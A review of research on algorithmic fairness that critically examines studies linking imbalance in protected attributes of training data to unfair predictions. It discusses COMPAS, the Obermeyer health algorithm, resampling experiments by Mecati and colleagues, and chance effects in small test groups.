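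All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. Let p be a group's base rate, a the average score of those who don't reoffend, and b the average score of those who do. The first condition makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so (1 − p)a + pb = p, or (1 − p)a = p(1 − b). Two groups with different values of p can have the same a and b only if a is 0 and b is 1, which is perfect prediction.

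Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the tool is given the true probability of reoffending for every combination of recorded attributes, which is equivalent to having unlimited data on every group. The conflict remains even then, so more records of the smaller group could not remove it.

COMPAS illustrates the trade-off in both directions. For race, a prediction of reoffending was about equally likely to be right (63% for black defendants and 59% for white ones), but the error rates differed widely. For sex, the error rates were almost equal, but because men reoffended more often than women, a high-risk score was more often right for men (61%) than for women (48%). Vetrò and colleagues did not test sufficiency, so sex in COMPAS looks nearly fair in two of their three columns.

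Base rates also help explain the result for age, where the balance measures were wrong. By Vetrò's figures, 56% of defendants under 25 reoffended, compared with 47% of those between 25 and 45 and 32% of those over 45. One would expect a tool that picks up this difference to produce large gaps in predictions between the three age groups, however evenly defendants are divided among them.

Imbalance can still do harm, because a classifier that has seen few members of a group may predict worse for them, which would change their positive predictive value or true positive rate and so their false positive rate. In Vetrò's example of the three suppliers, the program does best on the largest one. But COMPAS predicted correctly for 64% of black defendants, the larger group in the file, and 67% of white defendants.

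The base rates are also questionable. Chouldechova points out that the data record arrests, not offences, and that American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the statistics she cites. If the police catch offenders from one group more often, the recorded base rates will differ even where behaviour does not. The fault may therefore lie in the target variable, which a balance score does not take into account.

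### A fault in the target variable

The clearest example of such a fault is the hospital algorithm among Vetrò's cases, which chose patients for extra help by predicting their costs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Because black patients had less access to care, the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients.

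Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* treats this as label bias, where the recorded outcome is a distorted proxy for the one that matters. The remedy is to predict a more direct measure of medical need.

Changing the target in this way removes no patients from the file, so the numbers of black and white patients and all four balance scores stay the same, while the disparity changes a great deal. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that this evidence comes from only one algorithm at one medical centre, but it shows that a serious disparity can have a cause that no balance measure would detect.

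### Correlation and cause

Vetrò and colleagues concede part of this in their limitations. They write that, because they did not know what models had produced the existing scores, there may be confounding factors and imbalance alone may not explain the relation they observed. In a footnote, they make a partial exception for COMPAS, saying that the literature widely recognises imbalance in its input data as a relevant factor. That defence has the same weakness as the original claim, since the Broward file was not the tool's input data.

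Vetrò and his colleagues had more control over the four sources for which they trained the classifier themselves. However, they used only logistic regression, and they call for tests with other algorithms. Vetrò's solo article ends by noting many other technical and societal risk factors. This position is easier to defend than calling imbalance the main cause of the disparity in COMPAS.

A risk factor can be useful without being a cause. If low balance reliably accompanied unfair predictions, an auditor could use it to decide which systems to examine first. The cause matters when choosing a remedy. Collecting more records may help if a classifier was trained on too few members of a group, but it will not correct a bad target variable or equalise base rates.

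These situations are hard to tell apart using existing datasets, which differ in many ways at once. In an essay that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus make the general point that many different causal models can produce the same data, so the data alone are usually not enough to identify the right one. They recommend experiments and expert knowledge. For Vetrò's hypothesis, the obvious experiment is to change the balance of a dataset while keeping its source, target variable and list of classes the same.

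## Experiments that change the balance of the data

Mecati, Vetrò and Torchiano began running this kind of experiment in 2021. They take a real dataset, choose a distribution for one protected attribute, and resample the records to match it, adding records to some classes and dropping them from others. The result, a mutated dataset, has as many rows as the original. They split it at random into 70% for training and 30% for testing, as in the comparison of existing datasets.

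In all four studies below, the researchers resample the data before splitting it into training and test sets, so a group that is rare in the training data is equally rare in the test data. This affects how to interpret the results.

### Education in the credit-card data

Mecati, Vetrò and Torchiano (2021), in *Detecting Discrimination Risk in Automated Decision-Making Systems with Balance Measures*, varied the distribution of education levels among the 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. Education has six classes in that dataset, counting missing values. They used five of the distributions from their earlier test: perfect balance, "quasi balance", "one off", "half high" and "power 2". For each of the four unequal distributions, they tried six ways of assigning the shares to the classes. With 100 random draws per setting, this produced 2,500 mutated datasets. They used logistic regression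 to predict who would default.

These are the Spearman correlations between balance and unfairness:

| | Gini | Shannon | Simpson | Imbalance Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| True positive rates | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| False positive rates | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.05 |

All the correlations except −0.02 are statistically significant, but with 2,500 datasets any correlation stronger than about ±0.04 would be. A correlation of −0.10 means balance accounts for about 1% of the variation in how the datasets rank on unfairness.

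The Imbalance Ratio had the strongest correlations across the 30 rows of existing data but the weakest in this experiment. This is because the "one off" distribution leaves one class empty, which makes the Imbalance Ratio 0, but unfairness in those datasets was only moderate. An empty class also has nobody in the test set, so it cannot add to the measured gaps, and the experiment could not detect harm to a group that was missing altogether.

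Mean unfairness was highest for "power 2" and hardly differed among the other four distributions, but the spread grew with imbalance. The gap in true positive rates ranged from 0 to 23 percentage points and varied most in the most skewed datasets. Mecati and colleagues acknowledge that the downward trend in unfairness depends on looking at the extreme values. They still conclude that balance can be used to identify the risk, but list their use of a single attribute from a single dataset as a limitation.

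They also found that unfairness changed when they moved the same shares to different classes, especially in the skewed distributions, although the balance scores stayed the same.

### Sex in five datasets

In 2022, Mecati and colleagues varied the balance between the sexes in the credit-card, German credit and census data and the two sets of Portuguese school records. For each dataset, they set the share of one sex at nine levels from 1% to 50% and drew 100 samples at each level, which made 4,500 mutated datasets in total. They also measured sufficiency for the first time, with one gap for positive predictions and another for negative ones.

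Unfairness was generally highest when one sex was very rare. But the credit-card and census datasets, by far the largest of the five, showed less unfairness even at extreme imbalance. In these two, the link between imbalance and unfairness was much weaker for true positive rates and the reliability of positive predictions, and absent for the other three measures. The results for negative predictions were so irregular that Mecati and colleagues decided not to rely on them.

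From the curves they derived tentative cut-offs, below which they see a "relevant risk of unfairness". Since sex has two classes in these files, each cut-off can be converted into a minority share:

| Measure | Risk below | Equivalent minority share |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon | 0.50 | 11.0% |
| Gini | 0.40 | 11.3% |
| Simpson | 0.30 | 13.3% |
| Imbalance Ratio | 0.15 | 13.0% |

Mecati and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure has a relevant impact on the threshold. For two classes, however, the four thresholds express nearly the same rule on different scales, which is to be careful when one sex makes up less than about an eighth of the records. The experiment cannot locate this cutoff more precisely because it tested minority shares of 10% and 20% but none in between.

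An auditor who followed this rule would not flag the original census data, where a third of the records are women and the independence gap was 17 percentage points. The cut-offs also do not carry over to attributes with more classes. Every mutated dataset in the education study scored about 0.75 or more on Gini, so a cut-off of 0.4 would have flagged none of them.

### A search for thresholds

In her doctoral thesis, *A Study on Data Imbalance*, Mecati (2023) describes a more systematic attempt, which she had published with Vetrò and others as a conference paper in 2022. She looked for a training-data balance score s above which unfairness can be expected to stay below a chosen level f.

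She added a heart disease dataset and two on drug use to the previous five. Each of the eight datasets provided sex and one other attribute with five to seven classes, such as ethnicity or age. She also used four algorithms instead of one: logistic regression, support vector machines, random forests and k-nearest neighbours, all with default settings. This gave 14,400 classifications for sex and 27,200 for the other attributes.

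For sex, the correlations with balance were between −0.34 and −0.41 for true positive rates and the reliability of positive predictions. They were around −0.1 for false positive rates and negative predictions, and 0.01 for independence. For attributes with more classes, all the correlations were between −0.05 and 0.13, and the independence gap grew slightly as balance improved.

Mecati then built the thresholds separately for each combination of balance measure, unfairness measure and algorithm:

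1. Choose f from the lower part of the observed unfairness values, for instance the first quartile.
2. Find the classification whose unfairness is closest to f, and use the balance score of its training data as s. (Some versions average two such points.)
3. Do this for five ways of choosing f, and keep the most accurate pair of thresholds.
4. Test the thresholds on new mutated datasets. A prediction is right if balance is below s and unfairness above f, or the reverse.

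Step 2 is fragile because, when balance and unfairness are only weakly related, the classification closest to f could have almost any balance score. The Gini thresholds for sex range from 0.38 to 0.9999, which correspond to minority shares of 11% and 49.5%.

Average accuracy was about 70% for sex and 55% for the other attributes, but the other averages in the thesis show that these figures mean little. For sex, an auditor using the thresholds would have flagged about 75% of the unfair classifications, but also about 70% of the fair ones. For attributes with more classes, the auditor would have flagged fair classifications slightly more often than unfair ones (about 65% versus 60%).

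Accuracy looks better than this because f was so low that most classifications counted as unfair. For Gini, independence and logistic regression, f was 3.2 percentage points, and the published rates imply that about 75% of classifications exceeded it. Flagging every dataset would therefore have been right about 75% of the time, while the threshold was right 68% of the time. By the same calculation, flagging everything would have been more accurate in 17 of the 20 combinations that used Gini for sex. The most accurate Gini threshold was 0.9999, which had an accuracy of 85% and flags nearly every dataset.

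Mecati recognises that the thresholds tend to overestimate the risk. She also notes that she did not tune the algorithms and that choosing thresholds by a criterion other than accuracy might give different results. The new mutated datasets in step 4 came from the same eight sources, so the test does not show how a threshold would work on an unfamiliar dataset.

Resampling may also have created some of the unfairness. The credit-card file has about 18,000 women, so a 30,000-row file that is 99% women must repeat many of their records, and copies of the same record can end up in both the training and the test data. The 300 or so men in the resampled file can come from a pool of nearly 12,000, so few of their records need to be repeated. An algorithm that memorises its training data, as nearest neighbours can, would do better on the women partly because some of their test records were also in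 the training data. Splitting the file before resampling would remove this problem.

### Sex and education combined

In 2023, Mecati, Torchiano and colleagues studied combinations of attributes in *Measuring Imbalance on Intersectional Protected Attributes and on Target Variable*, again using the credit-card data. They removed the clients whose education was missing or unknown, which left 29,655 people across eight combinations of education (four classes) and sex (two). They then varied both attributes at once in 14,450 mutated datasets.

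They first tested whether the scores for single attributes predict the score for their combination. The adjusted R², the share of variation that a linear model explains, was 0.94 for Gini, 0.88 for Shannon, 0.85 for Simpson and 0.54 for the Imbalance Ratio.

Much of this follows from the formulas. If sex and education are unrelated in a file, the share of each combination is the product of two single shares. The Shannon index of the combination is then exactly one third of the index for sex plus two thirds of the index for education, while the fitted weights were 0.35 and 0.53. The Imbalance Ratio of the combination is the product of the two single ratios, so a model that adds them can't fit it well. The high figures therefore don't mean that an auditor can skip the combinations, because an auditor can learn little about a combination from the single scores when two attributes are closely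 related, as in the file of white women and black men.

Unfairness towards the combined groups was less predictable from the single attributes, with an adjusted R² between 0.39 and 0.63. The correlations between balance and unfairness for these groups were all negative, from −0.14 to −0.29.

Mecati and colleagues also tried to bring the recorded outcome into the score, which the original measures leave out. They treated each pairing of group and outcome, such as "woman who defaulted", as a class of its own and computed balance over these classes. The table gives the correlations between Gini and unfairness without and with the outcome:

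| | Sex | Sex and outcome | Education | Education and outcome | Both | Both and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | −0.14 | −0.04 | −0.09 | 0.24 | −0.16 | 0.01 |
| True positive rates | −0.40 | −0.31 | −0.06 | 0.22 | −0.26 | −0.10 |
| False positive rates | −0.15 | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.23 | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Sufficiency, positive predictions | −0.28 | −0.34 | −0.15 | −0.27 | −0.18 | −0.26 |
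| Sufficiency, negative predictions | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.02 | −0.29 | −0.15 | −0.30 |

Adding the outcome strengthened the correlations with sufficiency and weakened those with independence and separation. For education, it reversed the sign of the correlation, so better balance went with larger gaps. For the eight combined groups, adding the outcome had the opposite effect on the Imbalance Ratio, strengthening its correlations with independence and separation and weakening those with sufficiency.

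Mecati and colleagues advise users to choose a fairness criterion first and then a measure that suits it. The evidence for this advice is limited to one dataset, in which only 22% of clients defaulted, and they call for more datasets and for experiments that vary the outcome.

Another problem is that the combined score partly measures how rare an outcome is, because it reaches 1 only if every group has as many good outcomes as bad ones. In the loan example from the start of this reference, 50 of 100 borrowers in one group and 20 of 100 in the other repaid, which gives a combined Gini of 0.94. If only 20 had repaid in each group, the score would fall to 0.88, although the groups would no longer differ.

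### Differences that arise by chance

Suppose a classifier gives positive predictions to men and women at the same underlying rate of 50%, and the test set contains three women and several hundred men. The men's observed rate will be close to 50%. The chance that all or none of the women get a positive prediction is one in four, and the gap is then about 0.5. Otherwise, one or two of them do, and the gap is about 0.17. The expected gap is therefore about 0.25, even with no unfairness in the classifier.

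An unfairness measure is an absolute difference, so a chance gap in favour of women does not cancel out one in favour of men. Averaging over 100 random draws does not remove it. The same calculation for the five datasets in the 2022 study of sex gives these figures:

| Dataset | People in test set | In a 1% minority | Expected chance gap, 1% minority | Expected chance gap, equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
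| School records, mathematics | 119 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| School records, Portuguese | 195 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| German credit | 300 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Credit-card clients | 9,000 | 90 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Census income | 9,768 | 98 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Chance alone would therefore make unfairness rise steeply with imbalance in the three small datasets and only slightly in the two large ones, which is roughly what Mecati and colleagues observed.

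It could also explain which unfairness measures responded. A true positive rate is calculated only from people with a positive outcome. In the credit-card data, they are about 20 of the 90 people in a 1% minority, and the gap expected by chance rises to 0.09. The reliability of positive predictions also depends on a small subset. These were the two measures that still showed some effect in the large datasets, and they had the strongest correlations for sex in Mecati's thesis. In the education study, by contrast, the smallest non-empty group had about 140 people in the test set, and mean unfairness barely changed.

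Chance may explain these results, but a classifier trained on only a handful of women may also really predict worse for them, which would produce a similar pattern. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could resample only the training data and test every classifier on the same large test set, with enough people from each group. If the gaps still grow as the training data become less balanced, chance in the test set cannot be the reason.

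A statistical test can also show whether a gap is larger than chance would produce. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, object to fixed thresholds for unfairness because the same threshold applies to a group of 10 people and a group of 10,000. They propose a standard large-sample test when each combination of group and prediction contains at least 30 people, and a Bayesian method otherwise.

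Ferrara and colleagues also calculate how much evidence a small group can provide. If half of all people get a negative prediction, at least 9 members of a group of 10 must get one before the difference is significant at the 5% level. If 90% of all people get a negative prediction, a group needs at least 35 members for the difference to be significant, even if all of them get one. At the 50% rate assumed in the table above, no result for the one to three minority members in the small test sets could be significant on its own.

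### An experiment by another group

*Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* (2023) reports an experiment that avoids two of these difficulties. Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues at the Poznan University of Technology ran it to learn how fairness measures behave when groups or outcomes are unequal in number.

The researchers drew samples of 1,100 people from the census income data and varied the share of women from 1% to 99%. In every sample, half of the women and half of the men had high incomes, so there were no differences in base rates, which can produce unfairness whatever the share of women. The researchers trained six kinds of classifier and repeated each test 50 times. They kept the sign of each gap between women and men so that chance differences in opposite directions could cancel out in the average.

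The share of women, varied in one set of samples, affected the fairness measures much less than the share of people with high incomes, varied in another. This counts against the idea that under-representation alone consistently disadvantages a group, at least in these data. It also suggests that imbalance in the target variable deserves more attention than Vetrò gave it in his original measures.

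The experiment is weakest when one group is very small, which is also when the question matters most. Brzezinski and colleagues point out that several fairness measures often cannot be computed in this case, because nobody in the group has the relevant outcome or prediction. Their sample with 1% women contained 11 women, about four of whom would be in any test set.
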